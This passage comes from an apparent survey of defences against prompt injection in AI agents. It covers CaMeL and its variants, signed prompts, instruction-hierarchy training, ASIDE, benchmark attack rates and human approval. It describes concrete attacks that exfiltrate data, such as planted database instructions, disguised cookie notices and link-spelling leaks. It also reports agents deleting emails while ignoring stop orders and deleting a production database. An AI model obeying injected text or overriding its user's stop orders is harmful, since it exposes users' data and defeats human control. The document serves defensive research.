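All six designs give up some flexibility. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents that depend on the current kind of language model are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so they ask which narrower agents developers can build safely.

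### How CaMeL works

Willison had proposed the dual-LLM pattern in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). Two years later, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich developed it into CaMeL, the best-known system of the code-then-execute kind. Suppose a user asks, "Send Priya a summary of the supplier's latest email." CaMeL would handle the request roughly like this:

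1. The privileged model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but no emails. It writes a program:

```
mail = read_latest_email(sender="supplier")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this", mail)
send_email(to="Priya", body=summary)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it under the name `mail`, and the privileged model never reads it.
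3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns a summary. It has no tools, so a hostile sentence can change the summary but cannot add a step to the program.
4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. The summary inherits the labels of the email.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the organisation's policies. If Priya is not allowed to read the supplier's contract terms, it can block the email or, as TechSpot explains, ask the user to confirm it.

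The first three steps protect the *control flow*, which is the choice and order of actions. In the inbox attack, the user asked only for a summary, so the program contains no step that searches files or sends mail, and the stranger's sentence cannot trigger either. The last two steps protect the *data flow*. They matter when the plan already includes an action that an attacker could use, for example if the user asks the assistant to send a form to the address given in the supplier's email.

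Willison (2025) welcomed the design in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, after what he considered two and a half years of alarmingly little progress.

### What CaMeL costs

AgentDojo contains 97 ordinary tasks and 35 hostile goals across office work, Slack, banking and travel. According to Garby and colleagues, only two injections succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation. In one, the user had told the agent to make a payment as a document instructed, and the attacker had written the document. In the other, the agent quoted a hotel review word for word, which the benchmark's text search counted as a successful attack.

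Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with two models and found that the policy checks (step 5) roughly halved its score. They tried each of the 16 tasks three times without an attack, then tested nine attacks against each task. The totals for attacked runs differ because some runs did not finish.

| Model and setting | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
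| GPT-5.2, checks off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2, checks on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5, checks off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5, checks on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

Separating the plan from the untrusted text stopped over 99% of these attacks by itself, and the policy checks stopped the rest. But the checks also block many legitimate banking tasks, because they forbid what those tasks require. To pay a bill in a file, for example, an agent has to let text from that file determine the payment.

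The checks are still worth having. In about two-thirds of the pairings of task and attack, the attacker needed an action that no sensible plan for the task would contain, such as a payment when the user had asked for a list of recent transactions. These attacks fail with or without the checks. The checks matter in the remaining third, and an attacker who understood CaMeL would concentrate on those pairings. Even the separation has a gap. When told to follow a file's instructions precisely, CaMeL twice wrote a program that could carry out any tool call named in the file, which gave control back to the file's author.

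Randori, the agent that Garby and colleagues wrote in their own language, tries to recover the lost tasks. It first practises on a simulated bank account, where it can correct its program while no hostile text is present. The program it then runs on the real account may *endorse* specific untrusted data, which means declaring in advance that the data may determine a payment. With the model Qwen3.7-plus, Randori completed 36 of 48 tasks with endorsement and 30 without it. Endorsement also explains the two attacks that succeeded against it. Both times, the user had asked Randori to pay according to a file whose contents the attacker had replaced, and labels cannot show that a bill is false when the user has said to trust it.

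### Several agents, and agents that use a screen

CaMeL's protection can disappear when one agent gives work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL without extra policies. They planted an instruction in a database of job applicants to email the data to an outside address, then asked the system to send a colleague a summary of the applicants on Slack. The first agent fetched the records safely. The coordinating agent then pasted the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user and added an email to the outside address.

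Each agent had followed CaMeL's rules, but the hostile text became trusted when one agent passed it to the next. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this can happen in any hierarchy of two or more agents with a tool that returns untrusted text, if agents can use tool results in the instructions they give each other. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into an instruction, which may not depend on any tool result, and a set of values that the receiving planner can't read.

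Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on a version of AgentDojo that divides the work among specialised agents. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of runs without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The attack success rate for GPT-4.1 fell from 36.1% to zero, while GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without protection. They warn that GPT-5.5's result may reflect the benchmark's attacks more than the model, because attackers who adapt have broken every leading model in larger tests. Multi-CaMeL is also built on CaMeL's interpreter, so it has the same labelling gap that Garby and colleagues found.

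On AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks in managing industrial equipment, running CaMeL on each agent lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the share fell by 13.4 points. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average and by less than one point for those two. Most failures occurred because the agent had fixed its plan before seeing the data. If a search shows that the task needs another step, an ordinary agent can add it, but an agent running CaMeL can only follow branches already in its plan. Stronger models seem to include more of the branches they will need.

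This limitation is more serious for agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a planner write the whole program before anything read the screen. An average AgentDojo plan has about 5 tool calls and 4 branches, but their plans needed about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, mostly to prepare for problems such as pop-ups and failed clicks. This design kept at most 57% of the leading models' performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks.

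An attacker can also more easily misuse such a plan without changing it. A sensible plan for browsing the web includes a branch that closes any cookie notice. Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site. They call this *branch steering*. CaMeL's policies are little help, because "click at this position" might close a notice, delete a file or approve a payment, depending on what is on the screen.

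### Signed prompts

CaMeL's labels exist only inside its interpreter. Rajagopalan and Rao want provenance to travel with an instruction from one program to another. Their *authenticated prompt* contains the instruction, the user's original request, a link to the instruction it came from, a policy and a cryptographic signature that reveals any later change. If $A$ is the set of resources an instruction may use and $D$ the set it may not, an instruction that an agent derives from an earlier one gets

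$$A_{\text{new}} = A_{\text{old}} \cap A_{\text{tool}} \cap A_{\text{org}}, \qquad D_{\text{new}} = D_{\text{old}} \cup D_{\text{tool}} \cup D_{\text{org}}$$

where "tool" and "org" mark the policies of the tool and the organisation. Permissions can therefore shrink along a chain of instructions but never grow. If a user asks for an analysis of sales figures under a policy that forbids opening credentials, no later instruction in the chain can open them, whatever the agent has read in the meantime. Ordinary code checks the signature and the policy before each tool runs.

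Unlike the NCSC's rule, this scheme does not reduce an agent's privileges when it reads a stranger's email. If the user's request permits the agent to search files and send mail, an order in the email to forward the files can pass the check, because the agent signs the instructions it derives. Rajagopalan and Rao accept that their method does not verify intent or prevent the misuse of legitimate permissions.

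The paper reports detecting 100% of attacks with no false positives and 1.8% overhead. The tests covered six categories of attack, which the paper calls exhaustive: injection, obfuscation, gradual drift in meaning, poisoned context, chains of harmless-looking tool calls, and replayed prompts. The percentage is hard to interpret because the paper names only one representative attack for each category and leaves the full evaluation to appendices. Four of the six examples target passwords or credentials, an obvious thing for a policy to forbid. The defence against drift also relies on a score that may come from another language model, which fits poorly with the paper's claim of deterministic security.

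Rajagopalan and Rao call writing policies their biggest limitation, and one of their examples illustrates the difficulty. An agent tries to open a file called "cred.txt", and they report that a rule against names containing "credential" blocks it. Read literally, the rule does not match, because the name contains only "cred". The signatures guarantee that every tool will apply a rule exactly as written, including any mistakes in it.

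### When a useful agent needs all three

The obvious objection is that these limits forbid the combination of capabilities people want from agents. For example, an assistant that checks a supplier's invoice against a confidential contract and emails the supplier a reply needs access to untrusted text, private data and outgoing email. Meta concedes that its rule is a poor fit for some uses people want, especially agents that run unsupervised in the background.

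Meta's main answer is human approval, but people are poor at it. In an Anthropic study that Willison reported in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic calculated that the product's auto mode, which decides on such requests without asking the user, would have blocked 89% of these commands. Anthropic was promoting auto mode, and people might be more careful with their own files. Even so, an agent gains little protection if it meets the Rule of Two only because a tired user keeps clicking "approve". Approval is more likely to work if the agent seldom asks for it, and CaMeL's labels could help by limiting requests to cases where untrusted data is about to determine a sensitive action.

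Another approach is to split the job into stages. Meta suggests that an agent could research on the open web without any private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate externally before it opens internal files. An injected instruction from the web might still distort the agent's report, but it could not send the files anywhere. This suits research better than correspondence, where the agent has to send a reply after reading the files.

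A company can also offer stricter limits only to the people who need them. In June 2026 OpenAI released Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which uses fixed rules to restrict outgoing requests that could carry stolen data. OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, said it was not meant for everyone and sacrificed some usefulness to protect people at higher risk. Willison approved, but pointed out that the existence of Lockdown Mode implies that ChatGPT's ordinary settings do not robustly prevent a determined attacker from stealing data.

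Fixed rules can also have flaws. Claude's web-reading tool could open only addresses typed by the user, returned by a search or found on a page it had already read. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and told Claude to spell out the user's name by following them. The site's owner could read the user's name, home city and employer from the pages Claude visited. Anthropic fixed this by stopping the tool from following links on pages it had fetched. A programmer can at least find and repair a flaw in a fixed rule, as with the flaws behind SQL injection.

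The most direct argument against the rules is that models and their monitors may now be good enough to make the rules unnecessary. In a test of auto mode commissioned by Anthropic, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its latest models. A member of the Claude Code team joked that the announcement should have claimed to defeat the lethal trifecta. If the attempts had been independent, zero successes would still be consistent with a true success rate of about 0.4%. The attempts covered only 72 scenarios, so the uncertainty is greater.

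Willison wanted more independent confirmation and described an attack that auto mode might not catch. The instructions for a piece of software include downloading some model files before running the tests. This is routine, and nothing in the instructions looks like an attack, but the download program is malicious and steals whatever data it can reach. Willison responded by putting more effort into running agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. He had earlier advised developers to give coding agents only the login keys of test accounts with strict spending limits, so that a thief could do little with stolen keys.

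## Can a model learn to separate instructions from data?

Willison prefers agents that cannot reach anything harmful because he judges that a model will sooner or later mistake a stranger's text for an instruction. If he is wrong, the triad's gap may be temporary. Parameterised queries eventually fixed SQL injection, and a model that reliably treated a stranger's email as material to summarise would do much the same for the inbox attack. If nobody can build such a model, a framework has to assume that the model will sometimes mistake data for instructions, as the Rule of Two and CaMeL do. Instruction integrity would still be a sensible goal, but developers would have to enforce it outside the model instead of training it in.

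### Measuring separation

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, proposed a formal measure. They treat a model $g$ as a function with two inputs, one for instructions and one for data, whose output is a probability distribution over responses. Let $s$ be a task, $d$ some data and $x$ a *probe*, a short text that reads like an instruction. The measure compares the model's behaviour when the probe is in the data with its behaviour when the probe is in the instructions:

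$$\text{sep}_p(g) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,d,x)\sim p}\; \mathcal{D}\big(g(s,\, x+d),\; g(s+x,\, d)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ measures how much two distributions differ, the plus sign joins two texts, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over examples drawn from $p$. A model that only joined its two inputs would behave identically in both cases and score zero.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, because there are too many possible responses. Zverev and colleagues therefore look for a *witness*, a word that should appear only if the model obeys the probe. In one example, the task is to say whether a text about a product launch is positive or negative, and the probe asks for the name of a group of crows. If the word "murder" turns up in the response, the model has answered the question. The practical score is

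$$\widehat{\text{sep}} = \frac{\text{items where the model obeys the probe only as an instruction}}{\text{items where the model obeys the probe as an instruction}}$$

They also report a utility score, the share of all items where the model obeys the probe when the probe is in the instructions. They tested nine models on 9,160 items. The table gives separation scores, with utility in brackets.

| Model | Basic prompt | Best prompt found | After fine-tuning |
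|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56.6% (79.2%) | 89.5% (83.2%) | Not tested |
| GPT-4 | 20.8% (83.3%) | 95.3% (96.6%) | Not tested |
| Llama 2, 7B | 44.3% (83.3%) | 62.6% (59.7%) | 93.3% (16.5%) |
| Llama 3, 8B | 30.8% (86.0%) | 49.8% (74.0%) | 98.4% (51.6%) |
| Average of seven open models | 37.5% (67.8%) | 52.6% (62.3%) | 95.5% (50.0%) |

Fine-tuning produced high separation but made models much less likely to follow real instructions. Afterwards, Llama 2 followed only about one probe in six even when the probe was a real instruction. GPT-4 did well on both scores with a carefully worded prompt, but it still answered about 400 probes that it should have treated as data. It may also have had an advantage, because Zverev and colleagues used GPT-4 to generate much of the test.

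The basic-prompt scores are a little harsh because the models had no separate input for data. The researchers put the data in the user's message, and developers train models to do what users ask. More capable models were often worse at separating instructions from data, perhaps because they can do the assigned task and also follow an instruction in the data. Zverev and colleagues guessed that larger models and more training data would not solve the problem.

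The separation score also differs from judgment integrity, which compares a decision with and without the hostile text. A model that refused to classify any text containing a question would get a perfect separation score, but an outsider could stop it from classifying a text by adding a question.

### Training a ranking of sources

The best-known attempt to train this separation into a model came from OpenAI. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) ranks the parts of the context. The developer's system message comes first, then the user's messages, then the model's own outputs, and finally whatever tools return. The ranking matters only when instructions conflict. A chatbot that a developer has set up to sell cars should comply if a user asks it to reply in Spanish, but not if the user tells it to ignore its instructions and sell a car for a dollar.

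They generated training examples in two ways:

- **Instructions that agree.** They took a request such as a 20-line poem in Spanish, split it into pieces and placed the pieces at different levels. They then trained the model to respond as if it had received the whole request at once.
- **Instructions that conflict.** They trained the model to give the answer it would have given if it had never seen the lower-ranking instruction.

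They were stricter with web pages and trained the model never to follow an instruction found in one. They generated the injections with a second model, which they rewarded for confusing the first.

Wallace and colleagues applied this to GPT-3.5 Turbo and compared it with a version that had not seen these examples. Robustness improved by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of training. Training worked much better than explaining the ranking in the system prompt. The trained model refused more harmless requests in two test sets where those requests were written to look like attacks. Wallace and colleagues expected it to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks.

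Model providers now train this kind of ranking deliberately. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), ordinary training data also reinforces it, because the model nearly always obeys the system prompt in recorded conversations. Security therefore depends more on the surrounding software labeling text correctly. If an application mistakenly labels a stranger's text as the user's, the training makes the model more likely to obey it.

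*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) refines the ranking by using five levels and penalising a violation more heavily when it overrides a more important level. The paper compares the rule that tool output must not override the platform's safety rules to the ban on "writing up", which is half of Biba's 1977 integrity model.

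It is harder to tell what a model learns from such training. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) distinguishes two ways a model might resist an order hidden in a web page. It might recognise that the text came from a tool and is therefore only data, which would work however the attacker phrased the order. Or it might recognise a type of request it met in training, in which case an unfamiliar one would get through. Either could let a model resist the known attacks in a benchmark, so a good score doesn't show which one it learned.

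Ye and colleagues examined the internals of several models for signs of which speaker each model attributed a text to. The text's style affected this attribution more than its label did, and attacks succeeded more often when the attribution was wrong. If newer models work the same way, some of their improvement may come from familiarity with attacks rather than from separating instructions from data. That familiarity would still protect users from most of the attacks now in circulation.

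### Marking data inside the network

A label is another token, which the network has to learn to follow. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) instead marks every word of the data. A model first uses a table to replace each token with an *embedding*, a long list of numbers. In a standard model, the word "forward" gets the same embedding in the user's request and in a stranger's email, so the network has to infer from the surrounding text which one the word came from.

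ASIDE rotates the embedding of each data token by 90 degrees. It takes the numbers in pairs and changes each pair by a fixed rule:

$$(a, b) \;\mapsto\; (-b, a)$$

The rotation preserves the relations among the embeddings, so the network can reuse most of what it learned about the words. The rotation also does not increase the model's size. The application selects which tokens to rotate, so an attacker cannot undo the rotation by typing a false marker.

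Zverev and colleagues modified six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on about 52,000 ordinary tasks that included no attacks. Separation rose by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points over standard versions with the same training, usually with little change in usefulness. On four tests of indirect injection, the average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9%, from 15.3% to 8.8%, from 45.6% to 28.1% and from 45% to 36%. The success rate of direct attacks fell less, and on one test it did not fall at all.

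To check that the rotation was responsible, the researchers gave the injected text unrotated embeddings. The model then obeyed it almost twice as often.

The most informative result is that a simple classifier could tell instruction tokens and data tokens apart perfectly from the first layer of an ASIDE model. In a standard model, they became distinguishable only after several layers. The ASIDE models still followed some instructions in the data, even though the information about which tokens were data was fully available.

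The tests covered single exchanges with fairly small models, and they relied on the assumption that the application knows the role of every token. An email program usually does, but it is less clear what to do when a model copies text from one place to another. Willison (2026) describes an attack on Microsoft's Copilot for Word, found by Håkon Måløy, in which Copilot copies hidden instructions from a source document into the one it is helping write. The user may then treat the new document as their own work, and if another Copilot session draws on it, the instructions can spread again. To label that text correctly, the application would need a record that it originally came from a stranger's document.

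### Leading models in 2026

Attack success rates on leading models have fallen a long way. Late in 2025, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that strong attacks on the model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. In July 2026, *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quoted Anthropic's results for Opus 5 on another benchmark: 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% within 15. The rates within 15 attempts were 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

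The security company Gray Swan built that benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several model developers. It replays attacks that people wrote in public competitions. A later version has 1,804 attacks, 670 of them new, in 37 scenarios. On this version, Anthropic reports that attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 1.0% of the time against Claude Fable 5.1. Among other companies' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate, at 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. Opus 5's rate was now 4.8%, more than double its July figure. Anthropic had also begun to require outside testers to leave its safety filters on, but the comparison suggests how much a score depends on which attacks are used.

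These attacks do not adapt to the model's responses. Anthropic also reports results from an automated attacker that Gray Swan trained and tested on the same 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. The last column shows results with added detectors that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it.

| Model | Fixed attacks, within 15 attempts | Trained attacker, share of attempts | Trained attacker, scenarios broken | Share of attempts with detectors |
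|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% |
| Opus 5 | 4.8% | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 18.21% |
| Fable 5 | 6.5% | 86.87% | 40 of 40 | 34.09% |

The model did far worse against the trained attacker than against the fixed attacks. Anthropic calls the test with the trained attacker highly permissive, because real attackers rarely know the exact task in advance and risk detection if they keep trying. That is fair, and the figures are not estimates of what happens to ordinary users. But they show that a model can score very well against a fixed set of attacks and still fail against an attacker who has practised.

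The figure for Fable 5.1 covers two models. When a safety filter detects content about hacking, it passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8, and every successful attack in this test was against that model. Fable 5.1 itself answered 2,826 requests without a failure. If those were independent trials, its true failure rate would probably be below about 0.1%. But the filter did not choose them at random, and the attacker may not have practised against Fable 5.1 itself. The combined figure is still relevant to users of the product, since they get both models.

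Results also vary by setting. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in coding tests. When it operated a computer through the screen without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. However, Willison describes a public challenge in which about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts to extract a secret by emailing an assistant that ran on the same model, and none succeeded. In an outside test of Claude Code's auto mode, 720 attacks also failed.

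*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) documents that many published defences failed against attackers who adapted to them. A low attack success rate is therefore most convincing when the attackers knew the defence and had time to work on it.

### A low rate and a guarantee

Suppose an attack succeeds 0.5% of the time. Over 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1 - 0.005)^{1000} \approx 0.993$$

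or about 99%, with five successes expected on average.

Real attempts are not independent, which can help the defender. At 4.7% per attempt, at least one of a hundred independent attempts on Opus 4.5 would have succeeded about 99% of the time, but the measured rate was 63%. Some scenarios were evidently much harder than others, and repeated attempts on the harder ones did not help the attacker much.

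The dependence can also help the attacker. Anthropic points out that someone can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. Suppose 0.5% of wordings always work and the rest never do. An attacker who sends one wording at random will probably fail. But an attacker who first finds a working one, perhaps by testing on their own account, can use it against every assistant of that kind. The average success rate over all wordings would then be a poor measure of the victims' risk.

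A parameterised query guarantees that data stays separate from instructions, whereas training a model only makes failures rare, which leaves exceptions for an attacker to find. Whether a low failure rate is good enough depends on the harm a failure could do. A recruiter can tolerate an occasional weak candidate reaching an interview, but a company may not be able to recover money that its assistant has sent to a thief. Willison accepts that training has made attacks much harder but still advises against using a model where an injection could do irreversible damage.

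### What next-token prediction rules out

David C's argument against a complete cure starts from the fact that a language model only predicts the next token. On one reading, the model has nowhere to put the distinction between instructions and data. ASIDE is a counterexample. If $r_i$ records whether token $i$ is an instruction or data, an ASIDE model computes

$$P(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_n,\; r_1, \dots, r_n)$$

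It still predicts the next token, but it receives the roles separately from the words.

A better version of the argument is that a model has to use the data to produce its answer. A database can fix the structure of a query before it receives the surname. An assistant that summarises an email has to let the email's words affect its output, and the same network decides whether that output is a summary or a tool call. This explains why the data is hard to isolate, but it does not prove that every possible network will confuse data with instructions. A model that answered "OK" to everything would still predict tokens, yet it would never follow instructions hidden in the data. It would also be useless, so if separation is impossible, the reason must include the requirement that the model be useful, not just next-token prediction.

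There is also a mathematical version. A standard model gives each token $i$ a score $z_i$ and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} > 0$$

Every token therefore has some chance of coming next, including the tokens of a forbidden tool call. But this is true even when nobody is attacking, and the chance could be too small to matter. Cryptographers accept such risks, since anyone can guess a 128-bit key with probability $2^{-128}$. But they can usually also argue, from stated assumptions, that no practical attacker will do much better. Nobody has a comparable argument for language models that covers every email a stranger might send.

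So next-token prediction does not make separation impossible, though David C is right that current methods don't guarantee it. As Zverev and colleagues acknowledge, the failure of existing techniques cannot prove that separation is impossible, and a model that passes every test might still fail on the next email. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports Opus 5's perfect score in 129 browser scenarios alongside OpenAI's admission, the previous December, that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and the two are compatible.

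### Attacks without an injected instruction

Even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly would be misled by some false information. A false CV or an intruder's cover story works because the model processes it as data. A direct request can also be dangerous. In June 2026 Willison discussed reports that hackers had taken over prominent Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support chatbot to link the accounts to a new email address. The request came from the chatbot's user, as a legitimate instruction would, so Meta needed proof that the user owned the account.

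In a less obvious case from August 2026, Rehberger found an attack on Claude Code, running Opus 5 in auto mode, that he said worked 80% of the time. The attack gets the agent to download and unpack an archive, then run some code that uses a standard component of the programming language. One file in the archive has the same name as a file that this component needs, so the computer runs the attacker's version instead.

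Willison first discussed this as prompt injection. A reader pointed out that the model never mistakenly follows a malicious instruction from the website, and Willison agreed, calling it a "confused environment" attack. The agent's code named a familiar component, and the attacker had changed what that name referred to. Hardy's compiler had a similar problem with a file name. To avoid the attack, the agent would have had to notice the extra file and understand how the programming language searches for components. No ranking of instructions would have led it to check for the file.

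In a few runs, Claude noticed that something was wrong and tried to stop the malicious program. Auto mode, which had allowed the program to start, blocked the command to stop it.

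## Can the right action be specified in advance?

Auto mode blocked Claude's attempt to stop the malicious program because it misidentified which command was dangerous. Every proposed replacement for the triad also requires someone to decide what an agent should do before its behaviour can be assessed. Intent-to-execution integrity compares the agent's actions with what its user wanted, objective-based testing compares them with an outcome the organisation chose, and contextual integrity compares a flow of information with the norms of its setting.

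### Guessing what the user wants

A developer could leave that decision to a second model, which reads the user's request and judges whether each action fits it. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that this cannot replace asking the user. They offer four arguments, and then appeal to what companies actually do:

- **Requests are imprecise.** "Fix this bug" leaves open which files the agent may change. "Read the file and follow its instructions" authorises whatever an attacker has written in the file.
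- **Some of the missing information exists only in the user's head.** The right action may depend on who is asking, or on a limit the user never mentioned. In one study of software tasks that Wang and colleagues cite, letting agents ask questions raised their success by up to 74%.
- **The judge is also a model.** An attacker who can fool the agent may be able to fool the judge in the same way.
- **Stating a wish is more reliable than inferring it.** Software can instantly check a rule that the agent may read only the project folder. A model that has to decide whether the computer's list of user accounts is relevant to fixing a web application can only make an informed guess.

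The argument about missing information is the most durable, because a better model would still lack the information. If two people type the same words and want different things, no single interpretation can satisfy both.

A model can be better than a tired person at recognising a command that almost nobody would want, which qualifies the claim that people state their wishes more reliably. In the Anthropic study of Claude Code, auto mode would have stopped far more dangerous commands than the testers did. Recognising such commands is a different skill, though, from knowing which of two reasonable actions a particular user had in mind.

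### What 21 products do

Wang and colleagues also reviewed 59 papers and 21 agent products as of April 2026 and counted the ways each involves a person in security decisions.

| Mechanism | What the person does | Papers | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope settings | Chooses the folders, networks or services the agent may use | 4 | 16 |
| Approval prompts | Allows or refuses individual actions | 5 | 15 |
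| Written policies | Writes rules for the agent | 13 | 14 |
| Trust labels | Marks which data or tools to trust | 8 | 0 |
| Intent anchoring | Makes the request, which a model then compares with each action | 5 | 0 |

None of the products left security entirely to a model. Wang and colleagues treat this as a natural experiment in which 21 teams independently reached the same conclusion.

The evidence is weaker than that. Companies may like approval prompts because they are easy to build, or because a user who clicks "allow" shares the blame. The review relied on public documents, so it could have missed internal checks. The products also change quickly, and auto mode now decides many requests that Claude Code used to ask its user to approve.

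### Approval prompts and written rules

Wang and colleagues are just as critical of the mechanisms that companies do use. Asking Claude Code to reorganise a program's login code can set off dozens of approval prompts. A user who tires of them can click "always allow", which expands the agent's permissions each time. Only two of the products offered any way to reduce those permissions. In July 2025 Replit's programming agent deleted a production database, which Wang and colleagues trace to settings that let the agent write to live systems during development work.

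A system could ask the user less often. RTBAS, a research design, asks only about risky actions. It stopped every targeted attack in controlled experiments and reduced usefulness by 2%, but none of the 21 products had adopted it. Another design, AutoPermissions, predicted users' decisions with 85.1% accuracy. That might be accurate enough to draft a policy that the user then corrects. If it made the decisions itself, it would get about three wrong in a task with 20 requests.

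Written policies vary in how much they constrain the agent. Developers can write rules that ordinary software enforces. Other users mostly write plain English instructions in a file that the application adds to the context, and rely on the model to comply. Wang and colleagues compare this to asking the agent to promise to behave.

Security Boulevard's *Meta's AI Safety Chief Couldn't Stop Her Own Agent* (2026) describes how such a promise can fail without an attacker. Yue, the safety chief, had told an agent to do nothing to her inbox without her approval. The inbox was so large that the application had to compress the context, which dropped the instruction. The agent deleted hundreds of emails and kept going after two orders to stop, so Yue ran to the computer and shut it down. Her rule was clear and correct, but it failed because it existed only as text in the context and no other software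 enforced it.

### Progent and Conseca

Two research tools, Progent and Conseca, keep the rules outside the agent's control but differ in who writes them. Progent provides a small language for writing rules about individual tool calls and their details, which ordinary software then applies. Conseca has a language model write a policy for each request, subject to human review. Villa and colleagues add that Progent lets users update its policies as they make new requests, and complain that the two designs are hard to compare without a shared formal account of what a policy is for.

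Suppose a user asks the email assistant to send a supplier a corrected order. A standing Progent rule that allows mail only within the company would block the message. If the administrator relaxes the rule to allow outside addresses, it also allows the stranger's address. A user could add an exception for this supplier, but would have to add another for each new correspondent. Conseca could fit the request much more closely by producing a policy that allows one email to the supplier and nothing else.

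The fit depends on the model that writes the policy. Wang and colleagues report that when a model wrote rules for another tool, AgentSpec, it produced only 70.96% of the rules needed. If a task needs five rules and the omissions are independent, the chance of getting all five is

$$0.7096^5 \approx 0.18$$

A person reviewing the policy would have to notice a missing rule, which is harder than spotting a bad one. Progent avoids this problem when an expert writes the rules, but Qu and colleagues point out that writing a policy for every tool becomes impractical when users can install many add-ons written by strangers.

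Both tools work best for what Allahbakhsh and colleagues call a hard constraint, such as never taking a destructive action without a person's authorisation. Software can check such a constraint before each action. An operational objective can also be a threshold, such as a minimum accuracy for an assistant prioritising incidents under attack. Checking a single action can't establish whether the assistant meets that threshold, so someone has to assemble many incidents whose correct priority is already known.

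### Testing an agent that reviews papers

For some tasks, nobody has a list of correct answers. In one example from Qu and colleagues, an agent reviews a scientific paper containing the claim that leading experts consider it the best work in its field. Judgment integrity requires the agent to reach the same verdict with or without text that is irrelevant to the right answer. This looks circular, because the agent has to decide the paper's merit in the first place.

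It is only partly circular, because a tester needs to know only that the added sentence doesn't change the right score, not what that score is. If the tester inserts the boast into an existing paper, the experiments and proofs stay the same, so the score should too.

The agent's scores may vary from run to run, so the tester has to compare averages. Suppose the agent reviews each version 50 times, and the average rises from 5.8 to 6.3 out of 10 with a standard deviation of 1 in both sets. The 95% interval for the difference is about

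$$0.5 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{50} + \tfrac{1}{50}} \approx 0.5 \pm 0.4$$

The boast probably raised the score, by somewhere between 0.1 and 0.9 points. A careful tester would also try a neutral sentence of the same length, in case any change to the text moves the score.

How far this method reaches depends on the task and on the text:

| Task | Added text | Can the tester know that the right answer is unchanged? |
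|---|---|---|
| Read the total from an invoice | A plea for prompt payment | Yes, because the total is printed on the page |
| Score a paper | Praise from unnamed experts | Yes, if the score is meant to reflect only the research |
| Score a paper | A claim that another laboratory repeated the result | Only after finding out whether it is true and deciding how much it should count |
| Choose between two similar hotels | A true remark that one is quieter | No, because it depends on how much the guest minds noise |

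Passing such a test shows only that the agent resisted the sentences the tester tried, while the definition covers every irrelevant sentence an attacker could write. A developer can still use the test to compare two agents, or to check whether a new version has become easier to flatter.

Enforcing the property on a live submission is much harder, because the journal receives one version of the paper and nobody has a clean copy to compare it with. A filter would have to separate evidence from decoration. "Ours is the first method to solve this problem" may be an empty boast or the main reason to publish, and the filter would have to review the paper to determine which. Qu and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and call judgment integrity the least developed of their four properties.

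One reply to the charge that judgment integrity is vague is that defining it exposes a gap that other definitions do not cover. That is a good reason for researchers to study it, but a company could not sensibly promise its customers judgment integrity for paper reviews in general. It could promise that particular kinds of flattery had no measurable effect in a stated test.

### When the parties disagree

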